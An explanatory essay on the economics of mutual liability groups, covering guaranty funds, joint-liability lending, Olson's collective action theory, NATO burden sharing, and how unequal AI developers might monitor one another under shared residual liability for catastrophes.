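# Unequal members in mutual liability groups: who pays, who monitors, and what it means for AI developers

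## What is a mutual liability group, and why would its members watch each other?

A mutual liability group is a set of firms or people who must pay some or all of the losses caused by any one of them. Poor farmers form such groups when they sign for one another's loans. Employers in New York formed them to cover their workers' injury claims. Legislatures also create them. Every US state has a guaranty fund, which charges surviving insurers to pay the claims against failed ones.

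Such a group can pay victims or creditors when the party that owes them has no money left, and it can give each member a reason to care how carefully the others behave. The second effect is much less certain than the first. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed such a group for the companies that build the most capable AI models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for it, the rest would have to. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, discuss a similar rule, along with an insurer that those companies would jointly own.

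### One loss, three firms

Suppose firm A has assets of $30 million, firm B has $240 million and firm C has $40 million. An accident at A causes $100 million of damage. Who pays depends on the kind of liability that the law or a contract imposes.

Under individual liability, only A has to pay for the damage. It pays its $30 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $70 million.

When a court holds more than one party responsible, several liability makes each liable only for its own share of the damages. Suppose the court finds that B and C contributed to the accident, and it assigns 60% of the blame to A and 20% to each of the others. B and C pay $20 million each. A owes $60 million but pays only $30 million, and nobody makes up the difference. In the Minnesota case *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*, according to Justia's summary, a jury set damages at $224,200 and split the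 blame equally between the diocese and the injured woman's husband, whom she had not sued. Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* reports that the state's supreme court eventually held that a severally liable party cannot be made to pay more than its own share. The diocese therefore owed only its half, $112,100.

Under joint and several liability, each responsible party owes the victims the whole sum. The victims could collect all $100 million from B and leave B to recover what it can from the others. As Kornhauser (2013) explains in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, this moves the risk of a wrongdoer's insolvency from the victims to the solvent wrongdoers, so one wrongdoer in effect insures another. US law applies this rule to price-fixing firms and to the owners and users of hazardous-waste sites. The liable parties must still divide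 the cost among themselves. An older Minnesota rule, *604.02 Apportionment of Damages* (1978), divided any uncollectible amount among the other parties in proportion to their fault. B and C are equally at fault here, so each would pay $15 million on top of its $20 million.

Residual liability is the other members' liability for the part of a loss that the firm at fault cannot pay. A pays first, until it has nothing left. B and C then owe the remaining $70 million between them because they belong to the group, even if neither did anything wrong. The fraction each must cover is its liability share. If shares are proportional to assets, B's is six-sevenths and C's is one-seventh.

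| Kind of liability ($ million) | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Several (60/20/20) | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Joint and several, after settling up | 30 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Residual, shared by size | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

### How a group raises the money

An assessment is a charge levied on members to fund the group's payments. The formula for dividing it matters a good deal when members are unequal. An equal split of A's unpaid $70 million would take $35 million from each survivor, which B could bear but which is nearly everything C owns. A split by size, as in the table, avoids this by charging C less. A split by risk charges more to members whose conduct is more dangerous. This rewards care, but it can charge members more than they can pay. If a formula weighted B and C at three to four, for example, C would owe $40 million and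 fail as well.

Guaranty funds mostly charge insurers by size. They usually base the charge on the premiums that an insurer wrote in the preceding year, and most states cap the annual charge at 1% or 2% of those premiums, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* from the funds' national body, the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF). Under a 2% cap, an insurer with $10 billion of premiums pays at most $200 million a year, and one with $100 million pays at most $2 million. Friedman notes that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, charges banks by formulas that combine financial and risk measures.

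A group can collect money from its members before a loss or after it. Most guaranty funds wait for an insolvency and then bill the surviving insurers, so the failed insurer pays none of that bill. New York's fund collects in advance whenever its balance falls below $150 million, and Pennsylvania's workers' compensation fund does the same below $500 million. Before the Civil War, some American states ran funds that banks paid into beforehand, while others made the surviving banks legally responsible for a failed bank's debts. Weber's *Bank liability insurance schemes before 1865* found that both designs protected creditors well and that neither prevented panics. It also found that member banks failed somewhat more often than other banks, so shared liability evidently does not make members careful by itself.

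An insurer also has less reason to worry about a reckless rival if it can recover what it pays in assessments. Many states allow this through higher premiums, surcharges or tax credits. According to NCIGF, an insurer in Alabama can deduct 20% of an assessment from its premium tax in each of the next five years. It therefore gets back the whole amount, apart from interest.

### The firm that cannot pay

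Firm A is judgment-proof: it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable, so the unpaid part does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the consequences. An injurer chooses a level of care that costs *x* and leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident with loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But an injurer who is indifferent to risk and has only *y*, less than *L*, will minimise *x + p(x)y*. An injurer with $30,000, for example, treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Because care saves such an injurer less, it takes less care, and below some level of assets it takes none. It also enters dangerous businesses too readily and buys too little insurance. In the example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. The distortion is milder under a negligence rule,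 where an injurer who takes proper care is not liable.

Suppose A could cut the yearly chance of its accident from 2% to 1% by spending $500,000 a year on safety. Expected damage would fall by $1 million a year, twice the cost. But A can lose at most $30 million, so its own expected loss would fall by only $300,000 a year, and it would not spend the $500,000.

Residual liability doesn't change A's calculation, because A still stands to lose everything it has and no more. The other $700,000 of expected savings, which previously mattered only to the victims, now goes to B and C. Shavell considered extending liability to other parties who have some relationship with the injurer as one remedy. He expected this to reduce risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. B and C have the assets, but they may not be able to control A.

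### Peer monitoring

Peer monitoring is the effort members put into observing and correcting one another's conduct. Its economics comes largely from the study of small loans in poor countries, where lenders faced a version of the same problem, because a borrower with no collateral can gamble with the lender's money. *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) describes a borrower who chooses between a safe project and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but fails more often. The bank cannot see which project the borrower has chosen, but a neighbour can, and a neighbour who must pay part of the debt after a default has a reason to insist on the safe one. This arrangement also exposes the neighbour to a risk that the bank could bear more easily, but Stiglitz proved that the gain from monitoring outweighs this drawback when the co-signing payment is small.

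His proof assumes that neighbours learn about each other for free and choose their projects jointly. Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, show how much depends on this. In their model two borrowers each choose a probability of success *p*, and effort costs ½γ*p*². Success yields *Y*, out of which the borrower repays *r*, plus an extra *c* if her partner has failed. With a partner who succeeds with probability *q*, her expected payoff is

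*p*(*Y* − *r*) − *p*(1 − *q*)*c* − ½γ*p*².

When each borrower chooses alone, joint liability achieves nothing: once the interest rate has adjusted so that the lender breaks even, both try exactly as hard as they would under individual liability. Each treats the other's effort as fixed and ignores the cost that her own failure would lay on her partner. Only when they choose together does effort rise. Take *Y* = 8, γ = 10, *c* = 1 and a cost of funds of 1.2 per loan. The probability of success is 0.6 under individual liability, still 0.6 under joint liability with separate choices, and about 0.7 with joint choices. (The best possible value is 0.8.)

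If partners cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, somebody has to check. A member who monitors her partner gathers information about what the partner did, compares it with what they agreed, and imposes a penalty if the two differ. Suppose she detects a breach with probability *a* and can impose a penalty *S*. The partner keeps the bargain only if *a* × *S* is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Firm A gains $200,000 a year by skipping its safety spending, because it saves $500,000 but expects to lose an extra $300,000. B and C therefore need a penalty of at least $400,000 if they would catch A half the time, or $2 million if they would catch it one time in ten. Catching A more often costs more, and a member will pay for that only if it costs less than the payments she expects it to save her. Her motive to monitor therefore grows with *c*, the amount she would owe for her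 partner.

All three parts appear in the records of German village credit cooperatives, which Ghatak and Guinnane draw on. Members lived close together and knew each other's business. In 1892 the cooperative at Leer gave a borrower more time to repay after he and his son had been ill in a year of high potato prices. Its managers could tell whether a borrower had been unlucky or was acting in bad faith. The cooperative at Oberdrees expelled a member who did not repay.

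The best-known modern case is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lends to groups of about five and cuts off credit to the whole group if one member defaults. Stiglitz gives its default rate as about 2%, against 60% to 70% at some other lenders. The low rate can't be attributed to joint liability alone, because the bank also supervises borrowers closely, collects payments every week and promises further loans to those who repay. As of 1999, Ghatak and Guinnane found no clear evidence of how much each feature contributed.

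Larger and more anonymous groups have done worse. New York employers in the same trade could join a trust that covered all their workers' injury claims, with each employer accepting joint and several liability for the others. Many trusts were underfunded. By the end of 2011, the liabilities of the insolvent ones exceeded $810 million, according to IIABNY's *New York Worker's Compensation Self Insured Trusts* (2014), a guide from the state's insurance agents' association. Members received bills ranging from modest sums to millions of dollars, usually with very little documentation, and some needed a court order to get the figures. These employers had a strong reason to watch one another, but they seem to have lacked the information to do it, at least by the time the bills arrived.

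### Why each member would rather that another did it

In the example of A, B and C, suppose that watching A closely enough to make it spend on safety costs $300,000 a year. B and C together save $700,000, so the monitoring is worth paying for. But both of them save money no matter who does it. Monitoring is therefore a public good within the group, meaning that it benefits every member, including those who didn't help pay for it.

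With equal liability shares, B and C each save $350,000 if either of them spends $300,000 to watch A. Either would watch if it were sure the other would not, because it would still come out $50,000 ahead, but it would gain the full $350,000 if the other watched instead. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding, and the temptation grows with the size of the group. If seven equal firms stood behind A, each would save only $100,000, so none would spend $300,000 alone, even though the group as a whole would gain. Stiglitz adds that a member who reports an offender also incurs the offender's ill will.

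Experience with lending groups fits this. Grameen settled on groups of five by trial and error, and Ghatak and Guinnane cite a Ghanaian programme with groups of up to 100 people, in which the largest groups had serious trouble with supervision and collection. German rural cooperatives managed with 75 to 250 members, but elected managers screened the loans, so the cooperatives did not rely on all members watching each other. For most loans, a single co-signer was liable if the borrower did not repay.

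Most of these models assume that members are alike. If B and C have liability shares in proportion to their assets, monitoring saves B $600,000 and C $100,000. B will pay for the monitoring alone but C never will, so C benefits for free. The economist Mancur Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the large by the small. The case for such groups depends on two questions, one of which is who pays for monitoring when members are unequal, and whether the largest member does so in practice.

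The other concerns attitudes to risk. People who choose their own partners tend to choose partners like themselves. In Ghatak and Guinnane's model, a safe borrower who succeeds 90% of the time loses 0.27*c* by taking on a partner who succeeds 60% of the time, while the risky partner gains only 0.18*c* and so cannot pay enough to be let in. When a legislature imposes a group on a whole industry, members do not sort themselves this way. Some may be cautious, and others may have a great deal to gain from a gamble. Those with more to gain need closer monitoring or heavier penalties to deter them, and they may have little wish to restrain anyone else. It is unclear whether members who differ this much can police each other.

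## When do large members pay for small ones?

Mancur Olson gave the best-known answer to this question in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that free riding usually prevents large groups from acting together to further a common interest, although many social scientists of his time assumed that groups with a common interest would do so. He was more hopeful about small groups, but expected them to do less than their common interest required.

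Olson also expected small groups to exploit their largest members, by which he meant that those members would bear a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. Someone who receives half the benefit and pays four-fifths of the cost is exploited in this sense, even if they are glad to have paid and are still richer than everyone else. Olson regretted the word's moral overtones.

### Why the others stop

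Olson built his model around property owners who want a lower property tax. Suppose an estate owner holds half the taxable property in a district, a farmer holds a third and a shopkeeper holds a sixth. Lobbying costs $25,000 a month. The first month of lobbying would save the owners a combined $120,000 in tax, and each further month would save $12,000 less than the one before.

Together they should pay for eight months, because the eighth saves $36,000 and a ninth would save only $24,000. The estate owner receives half of any saving. On her own, she would pay for six months, because the sixth saves her $30,000 and a seventh would save her only $24,000. On his own, the farmer would pay for four. The shopkeeper would pay for none, because even the first month would save him only $20,000.

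Suppose the farmer begins by paying for four months. The estate owner wants six in all, so she adds two. The farmer wants only four in all, so he cuts his own contribution to two. She makes up the difference, he cuts again, and they stop adjusting only when she pays for all six and he pays for none. A seventh month would bring him $16,000, well below its cost, and nobody can exclude him from the lower tax.

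The estate owner has spent $150,000 to save $270,000, so she is $120,000 ahead. The farmer has only two-thirds of her stake but is $180,000 ahead.

In general, let *T* be the amount of the public good, *V* its value to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to a particular member. That member will go on buying until

*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*,

which means until its own gain from a little more equals the cost of a little more. The group would do best by continuing until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Since *F* is less than one, the member stops too soon, and it stops sooner the smaller its fraction is. Everyone else has a smaller *F* still, and so has already had enough by the time the largest member stops.

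A member will buy the good alone if its own gain exceeds the total cost, or *F* > *C*/*V*. The estate owner meets this condition easily, because six months of lobbying cost 28% of what they save and she receives 50% of the savings. Olson calls a group with at least one such member privileged. Inequality can make a group privileged. Six owners with a sixth of the property each would buy no lobbying, although eight months of it would leave them $424,000 better off in total. An unequal group is therefore more likely to get something done, but one member is also more likely to pay most of the cost.

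If no member passes the test, the outcome depends on whether members notice what the others do. In what Olson calls an intermediate group, one member's refusal to pay visibly raises the burden on the rest, who may then stop paying too. Olson thought that theory could not settle whether fear of this would keep everyone contributing. In a latent group, which is larger, nobody notices if one member doesn't pay. Such a group needs what he calls selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or punish those who don't.

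The three owners can remove both the shortfall and the exploitation by splitting the cost of each month in the same proportions as the saving. The estate owner then pays $12,500 a month, the farmer about $8,300 and the shopkeeper about $4,200, and each wants exactly eight months. Olson shows that under any other split, some member pays a larger share of the extra cost than it receives of the extra benefit, and in a voluntary group that member will stop early.

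### Do more members make it worse?

Olson thought that larger groups would do worse partly because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In 1988 Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, objected that this holds only if the good costs more when more people use it. They imagine a university department in which anyone may use any computer terminal. Somebody who buys a $500 terminal for a department of ten gains a tenth of the access she needs, so the purchase is worthwhile only if she values full access at $5,000 or more. In a department of a hundred she would have to value it at $50,000. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, so a rich landowner who would build one for her own use would still build it if more neighbours moved in.

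Larger groups can even be more likely to get goods of that kind. If one person in a hundred both wants the good enough and has the money to buy it, the chance that a group includes such a person is about 10% for a group of ten, about 63% for a group of a hundred, and almost 100% for a group of a thousand. Inequality also reduces the number of people who need to pay. Oliver and Marwell consider a $125 software package and users who would give $5 each on average. If every user would give exactly $5, it takes 25 of them to buy it. If the amounts vary moderately around the same average, it takes only the 20 most generous people in a group of a hundred, or the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000.

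### Wealth, preference and productivity

Olson admitted that his sketch oversimplified by comparing money spent with money gained. People cannot always turn a public good into cash, and a member that has already spent heavily will value its remaining income more. Members who enjoy the good for free are in effect richer, and may want to buy some of it themselves. Both effects stop the largest member from paying for everything.

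The standard model of voluntary contributions takes this into account. A member with wealth *w* spends *z* on the public good and keeps *x* = *w* − *z* for itself. Each unit it spends produces *a* units of the good, and everyone enjoys the total, *G*. A convenient formula for a member's satisfaction is *xG*ᵅ, where α measures how much the member cares about the public good. Members choose independently, and the outcome is an equilibrium if no member would change its contribution after seeing what the others gave. A member that contributes does so until *x* = *G*/(*a*α). A member whose wealth is less than *G*/(*a*α) gives nothing.

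Suppose three members differ only in wealth, with 1, 2 and 3 units, and *a* and α are 1 for all of them. Every contributor then wants to keep an amount equal to *G*. If all three contributed, each would keep a quarter of their combined wealth of 6, or 1.5. The poorest member has only 1, so it gives nothing. The other two divide their combined 5 into three equal parts, one for each of them and one for the public good. Each keeps 5/3, so the member with 2 gives 1/3 and the member with 3 gives 4/3. The richest member owns half the group's wealth and pays 80% of the cost.

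This result does not depend on the formula. When members have the same preferences and productivity, the amount a contributor wants to keep depends only on *G*, which is the same for all. So every contributor keeps the same amount and contributes the rest, and a richer member gives more in total and as a fraction of its wealth. The argument requires only that members want more of both private consumption and the public good as they grow richer.

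Both contributors end with a satisfaction of 25/9, or about 2.8, while the member that pays nothing ends with about 1.7, so the exploited member is not a victim in any ordinary sense. The group as a whole loses because its members provide only 5/3 units of the public good, when an efficient outcome would have 3.

Members of equal wealth can differ in how much they value the good, and then the member who values it most pays the most. They can also differ in productivity, in which case the most productive member pays the most. The table gives an example of each, along with two in which poorer members value the good more or are more productive.

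| What differs between the three members | Contributions | Public good |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 1/3, 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Preference (α) of 1/2, 3/4 and 1; wealth of 1 each | 0, 1/5, 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Productivity (*a*) of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2; wealth of 1 each | 0, 1/6, 4/9 | 5/18 |
| Wealth of 1, 2 and 3; preference of 1, 1/3 and 1/6 | 2/5, 1/5, 0 | 3/5 |
| Wealth of 1, 2 and 3; productivity of 1, 1/3 and 1/6 | 4/9, 1/3, 0 | 5/9 |

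Exploitation hurts more when it comes from differences in productivity. In that example, all three members start with the same wealth and want the same things, but the most productive one ends with a satisfaction of 0.15, against 0.23 for the next most productive and 0.28 for the member that contributes nothing. The most productive member ends up worst off because the others can rely on it to do the work.

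The last two rows reverse the usual pattern. When the poorest member cares most about the public good, it gives 40% of its wealth and the richest gives nothing. The same happens when the poorest member is by far the most productive. Israel and the United States seem to be a similar case. Israel has a far smaller economy, but it spent 5.2% of its GDP on its armed forces in 2014, against 3.5% for the United States. Israel has hostile neighbours, and it can defend its region without shipping an army there.

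So a "large" member must be one that has a large stake in the good or can provide it cheaply. Wealth is often a fair proxy for the size of the stake, as with landowners and property tax, but not always.

### What breaks the pattern

All of this assumes that a contribution benefits every member alike, but many contributions also bring the contributor a private benefit. A country that raises an army to help its allies can use the same army to put down a rebellion. Private benefits give small members a reason to spend that is unrelated to the group, so they narrow the gap between what the group spends and what it should spend, and can spread the cost more evenly. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) concludes that allies who distrust one another may therefore end up with larger combined forces than allies who get on well, since each also arms against the others.

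The model also assumes that members do not bargain or try to manipulate one another. Suppose the member with wealth 3 could announce a contribution and bind itself never to add to it. It would do best by announcing 1/2. The member with wealth 2 would then raise its contribution to 3/4, so the poorer of the two contributors would pay more than the richer one. The total would fall from 5/3 to 5/4, but the richest member's satisfaction would rise from 2.8 to 3.1.

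The richest member can't easily commit to giving only 1/2. Once the other member has given its 3/4, the richest would like to raise its own contribution to 9/8, and everybody knows it. Olson thought that large members bargain badly for this reason. A large member that withholds its contribution hurts itself more than anyone else. It also has less to win, because even if it succeeds it can extract only a modest sum from a small member, while a small member that holds out may gain a great deal. These arguments are plausible for allies facing a common enemy, but weaker where the large member can survive for a while without the good or can expel members who don't contribute.

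Contributions must also be substitutes, so that a unit from one member does as much good as a unit from any other. They aren't substitutes in a sea wall around an island, where each landowner maintains a stretch and the water comes in at the lowest point. If members with wealth of 1, 2 and 3 each build one stretch, the poorest will build to a height of at most 1/2, and the others gain nothing by building higher. If they all build to that height, they pay the same amount, which is half of the poorest member's wealth and a sixth of the richest's. The two richer members can get better protection only by paying for the poorest member's stretch, and each would rather the other did so.

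At the other extreme, only the best effort counts. The world needs one vaccine for a disease, and a laboratory that develops the second-best one adds little. The most capable member may then do all the work. Monitoring a risky partner may be partly like this, if one competent monitor is enough.

Large members can also exploit small ones when members' activities harm each other. Suppose one fishing firm has 5 boats and another has 10. Each boat earns its owner 8 but crowds the waters, which costs each firm 5. The larger firm earns 80 and loses 75, for a gain of 5. The smaller earns 40 and loses the same 75, for a loss of 35, mostly because of the larger firm's boats. A group whose members insure one another's accidents could have both kinds of exploitation at once if its largest member also creates most of the danger.

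### What happened in NATO

NATO is the most studied test of Olson's claim. If an alliance deters attacks on any of its members, its military strength is a public good for all of them. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are identical except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and income. Suppose Big Atlantis begins by providing twice as much defence as Little Atlantis. An additional unit costs both countries the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because twice as many people benefit from it. So either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and Big Atlantis's share of the burden will grow.

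Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger members of NATO would spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence, and compared 14 members' spending in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product, Britain 7.0%, West Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the percentage it spent was .490, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test, and they report that the result holds when they control for income per head.

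That is moderate support, and it depends heavily on the United States, which came first in both rankings. Without it, the correlation among the other 13 members falls to about .36, which is no longer significant. Portugal lowers the correlation because it had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest rate of spending (7.7%). Without Portugal, the correlation would be about .73. Olson and Zeckhauser mention Portugal's campaign against the independence movement in Angola as an example of spending for a purely national purpose. The figures fit the theory fairly well if Portugal is excluded for that reason, but the United States would then have to be excluded on the same grounds.

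The correlation later weakened, according to research reviewed in *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer 2015). Sandler and Forbes (1980) found that it fell from .319 in 1960 to .099 in 1975 and was no longer statistically significant after 1967. Oneal and Diehl (1994) controlled for Soviet spending and several other influences and found that larger members still spent more after 1967, but the effect was about a quarter of its earlier size.

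One explanation for the decline is that defence became less of a shared good after NATO adopted a strategy of "flexible response" in 1967, which relied less on the threat of all-out nuclear war. A nuclear deterrent can cover every ally, but tanks and air defences mainly protect the place where they are stationed, so a small country that wanted protection had to buy more of its own. Plümper and Neumayer are not fully persuaded. They point out that better defences of its own might make the United States more willing to fight for its allies, which would benefit them too.

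Their main objection is that comparing how much countries spend cannot show who is free riding, because a large country has military interests all over the world and would spend more than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They looked instead at how Cold War rivalry changed each ally's budget, using data from 1956 to 1988. For each smaller member, they estimated how much its spending grew when American spending grew, and how much it grew when Soviet spending was growing faster than American. They counted a country as doing its share if it fully matched either, or partly matched both so that the two responses added up to at least 1, and as a free rider if the sum was below 1.

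By this test, all but one of the smaller allies were free riders. The larger ones, such as Britain and West Germany, did not free ride any less than the very small ones. Once Plümper and Neumayer set Portugal aside as an outlier, they found that free riding varied with geography. It was lower among countries that bordered the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) or lay within 150 miles of it by sea, and higher among countries whose capitals were further from Moscow.

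Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method would not detect exploitation by a country that started with a tiny army and then increased its budget in step with the United States. It is still a better test than the original correlation, and it supports only half of Olson's claim. The smaller allies did rely on the United States, which was far larger than any of them. Among those allies, however, exposure to the danger, rather than size, predicted effort, as one would expect if a member's stake matters more than its wealth.

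Events since the Cold War fit that reading reasonably well. In the 1990s, a member's income was not significantly related to the share of it spent on defence, though evidence of a relation returned after 2002. Greece and Turkey, which feared each other, spent 3.6% and 3.7% of GDP on defence in 2000, while Britain spent 2.4% and Germany 1.5%. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, small members generally free rode less than the theory implies, even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

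NATO has also tried to replace voluntary contributions with a common standard. At a 2014 summit in Wales, its members set a goal of spending 2% of GDP on defence, which would make contributions proportional to income if everyone kept to it. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, notes that Europeans still spend considerably less than Americans, both per head and as a share of GDP, and takes this as a sign of free riding. It may well be one, but some of the American money pays for forces in the Pacific, which the United States would want even without allies in Europe.

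## Who gains from watching whom when liability shares are unequal?

Olson's property owners wanted a lower tax, which was imposed by someone outside their group. In a mutual liability group, the members themselves create the risk, so the member with the most reason to monitor the others may also be the one that most needs monitoring. Friedman expects residual liability to give every AI firm a reason to monitor the others. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the unpaid loss a firm would have to cover, which varies with which firm fails.

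### What a survivor owes

Suppose each member has a listed share based on its size, as in most guaranty funds, and the shares add up to 1.

If member *j* fails, it cannot pay its own share, and the survivors' shares add up to only 1 − *s*ⱼ. To cover the whole loss they must scale their shares up, so member *i* pays

*s*ᵢ / (1 − *s*ⱼ)

of it. One insurance statute, reprinted as LegalFix's *Section 3. Insurer Participation in Association*, applies the same arithmetic to an association whose members cover its deficits. Some members may reach a legal limit on what they pay in a year. The rest then divide the remainder by premiums, leaving the premiums of the capped members out of the total.

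Let *U* be the loss that *j* cannot pay, and let Δ*p* be the amount by which watching *j* cuts its yearly chance of disaster. Watching saves the survivors Δ*p* × *U* a year between them. Member *i*'s part of that saving is

*s*ᵢ / (1 − *s*ⱼ) × Δ*p* × *U*,

and *i* will pay for the watching alone if this exceeds the cost. The formula assumes that *i* cares only about its expected payments and can afford to make them.

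### Five firms

In this illustration, five firms have listed shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. A disaster at any of them leaves $100 billion unpaid, and watching a firm cuts its yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. That reduction saves the other four firms a combined $100 million a year on average. The table shows how this sum is divided among them.

| Firm watched | Gain to 50% firm ($ million) | Gain to 20% firm | Gain to 15% firm | Gain to 10% firm | Gain to 5% firm |
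|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% firm | – | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% firm | 62.5 | – | 18.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 15% firm | 58.8 | 23.5 | – | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 10% firm | 55.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 | – | 5.6 |
| 5% firm | 52.6 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 10.5 | – |

If it costs $45 million a year to watch one firm, the dominant firm will watch all four of the others. It spends $180 million and saves about $230 million, so it comes out about $50 million ahead. The 20% firm spends nothing and saves $67 million because the dominant firm watches the three smaller members, so, like Olson's farmer, it gains more than the member that pays.

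Nobody watches the dominant firm. The 20% firm has the most to gain from watching it, but would spend $45 million to save $40 million. The four smaller firms together would save $100 million, so the group passes up a net benefit of $55 million a year. The dominant firm is the only unwatched member when watching a member costs between $40 million and $52.6 million. Below $40 million, the 20% firm would watch it, and above $62.5 million, nobody would watch anyone.

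This result depends as much on how the other half of the liability is divided as on the dominant firm's size. In a group with shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, the second firm would gain $90 million from watching the first and would willingly pay to do so. If ten firms with 5% each made up the other half, each would gain at most $10 million.

An unwatched dominant firm may not be very dangerous. It probably has more to lose than the others and so takes more care, as Shavell's model implies. It can also pay for more of the damage it does. If the dominant firm could cover $60 billion of the $100 billion itself, the 20% firm's gain from watching it would fall to $16 million, but the other firms would also have less left to pay.

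On the other hand, a large firm may do more of whatever is dangerous. Friedman would set shares by riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, the size of a firm's models and its revenue from AI. The firm with the largest share would then have the highest estimated risk, and it could still be the one that nobody watches. But Friedman's reply to a related worry also applies here, that the more reckless a firm becomes, the more its peers gain by restraining it. If watching the dominant firm cut its risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the 20% firm would gain $80 million, so it would watch.

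A firm can also lose or gain business from a rival's disaster, apart from any assessments. Trout and colleagues argue that AI companies already share a reputation, so an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt all of them. If a disaster at the dominant firm would also cost the 20% firm $10 billion in business, its gain from watching would rise from $40 million to $50 million, which is enough to make watching worthwhile. If it instead expected to win $10 billion in business from the dominant firm's customers, its gain from watching would drop to $30 million.

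The four smaller firms could also hire an inspector together, so the dominant firm would go unwatched only if they failed to organise. If they divided the $45 million cost in proportion to their shares, they would pay $18 million, $13.5 million, $9 million and $4.5 million, and each would save more than twice what it paid. None would gain by refusing if each believed that the inspection would collapse without its money. A firm that doubted this would have a reason to free ride, and if each firm expected the others not to contribute, none would.

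### Members that cannot pay their share

If the dominant firm fails, the 5% firm owes $10 billion. Suppose it has only $2 billion. It cannot lose the other $8 billion, so watching the dominant firm is worth $2 million a year to it and not $10 million. In other words, it is judgment-proof as a guarantor. For a member with assets of *w*ᵢ, the gain becomes

Δ*p* × the smaller of *w*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ*U* / (1 − *s*ⱼ).

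If the victims bear the missing $8 billion, nothing changes for the other firms. If the other survivors must cover it, the 20% firm's bill rises from $40 billion to $43.6 billion, and its gain from watching rises to $43.6 million, still just short of the cost of watching. Now suppose the 10% firm also has only $2 billion. The two richest survivors then owe $96 billion, and the 20% firm's part is $54.9 billion. If it has that much money, it now has reason to watch the dominant firm on its own. So when the smallest members can't pay their shares, the second-largest member can have more reason to watch.

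The larger the disaster, the more a firm's gain from watching depends on its assets rather than its share. If the dominant firm left $1 trillion unpaid, the 20% firm would owe $400 billion. If it had only $100 billion in assets, it could lose only that much, so it would gain $100 million from watching, a quarter of what the original formula implies. If a catastrophe were big enough to bankrupt every surviving firm, each firm's gain from watching would be proportional to its assets, regardless of its listed share.

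Lenders face a similar difficulty with borrowers who have little to lose. *A little skin in the game* (2018) treats individual liability and pure joint liability as two ends of a range and argues that neither is likely to be best. It studies loans in between, in which borrowers guarantee one another and also put up some collateral of their own.

### When one watcher is enough, and when it isn't

The example treats watching as something a firm either buys or doesn't, but a firm can usually watch more or less closely. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, offers a simple model of such choices. Member *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and receives *v*ᵢ if the system works. Its expected payoff is

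*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the group's effective effort. *F* may be the sum of all members' efforts, the largest single effort or the smallest.

When members' monitoring efforts add together, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the monitoring. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars a year on watching the dominant firm saves the other four a total of $20√*x* million. The 20% firm gets 40% of the saving, so it spends $16 million. The others would have spent only $9 million, $4 million and $1 million on their own, so they add nothing. The four together would do best to spend $100 million. The dominant firm no longer goes unwatched, but it gets about a sixth of the attention it should. By the same formula, the dominant firm would spend nearly $28 million on watching the smallest firm.

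If only the best single effort counts, Varian expects the same outcome, though when several members are willing to act, each may wait for another. In both cases, the work may fall to a member that pays more to do it than another would. Suppose the dominant firm's fixed cost is still $45 million, but the 20% firm has found a way to watch the 5% firm for $25 million. The 20% firm would gain only $21.1 million before paying that cost, so it leaves the job to the dominant firm, which pays $20 million more for the same result.

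The group's protection depends on its weakest effort if each partner must watch a different part of the dominant firm's business and disaster comes through the part watched least. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then determines how much everyone spends. Here that is the 5% firm, which spends $1 million. The others gain nothing by spending more, so the four spend $4 million in all and save $20 million. If the 5% firm has only $2 billion to lose, it will spend $40,000, and the saving falls to $4 million. A poor member can therefore do serious harm to this kind of group, but it does little harm when efforts add up, because nobody was relying on it.

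Varian also shows that, when some members find watching harder than others, adding members makes a system safer if safety depends on their total effort and less safe if it depends on the lowest effort by any member. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds watching very easy and someone who finds it very hard.

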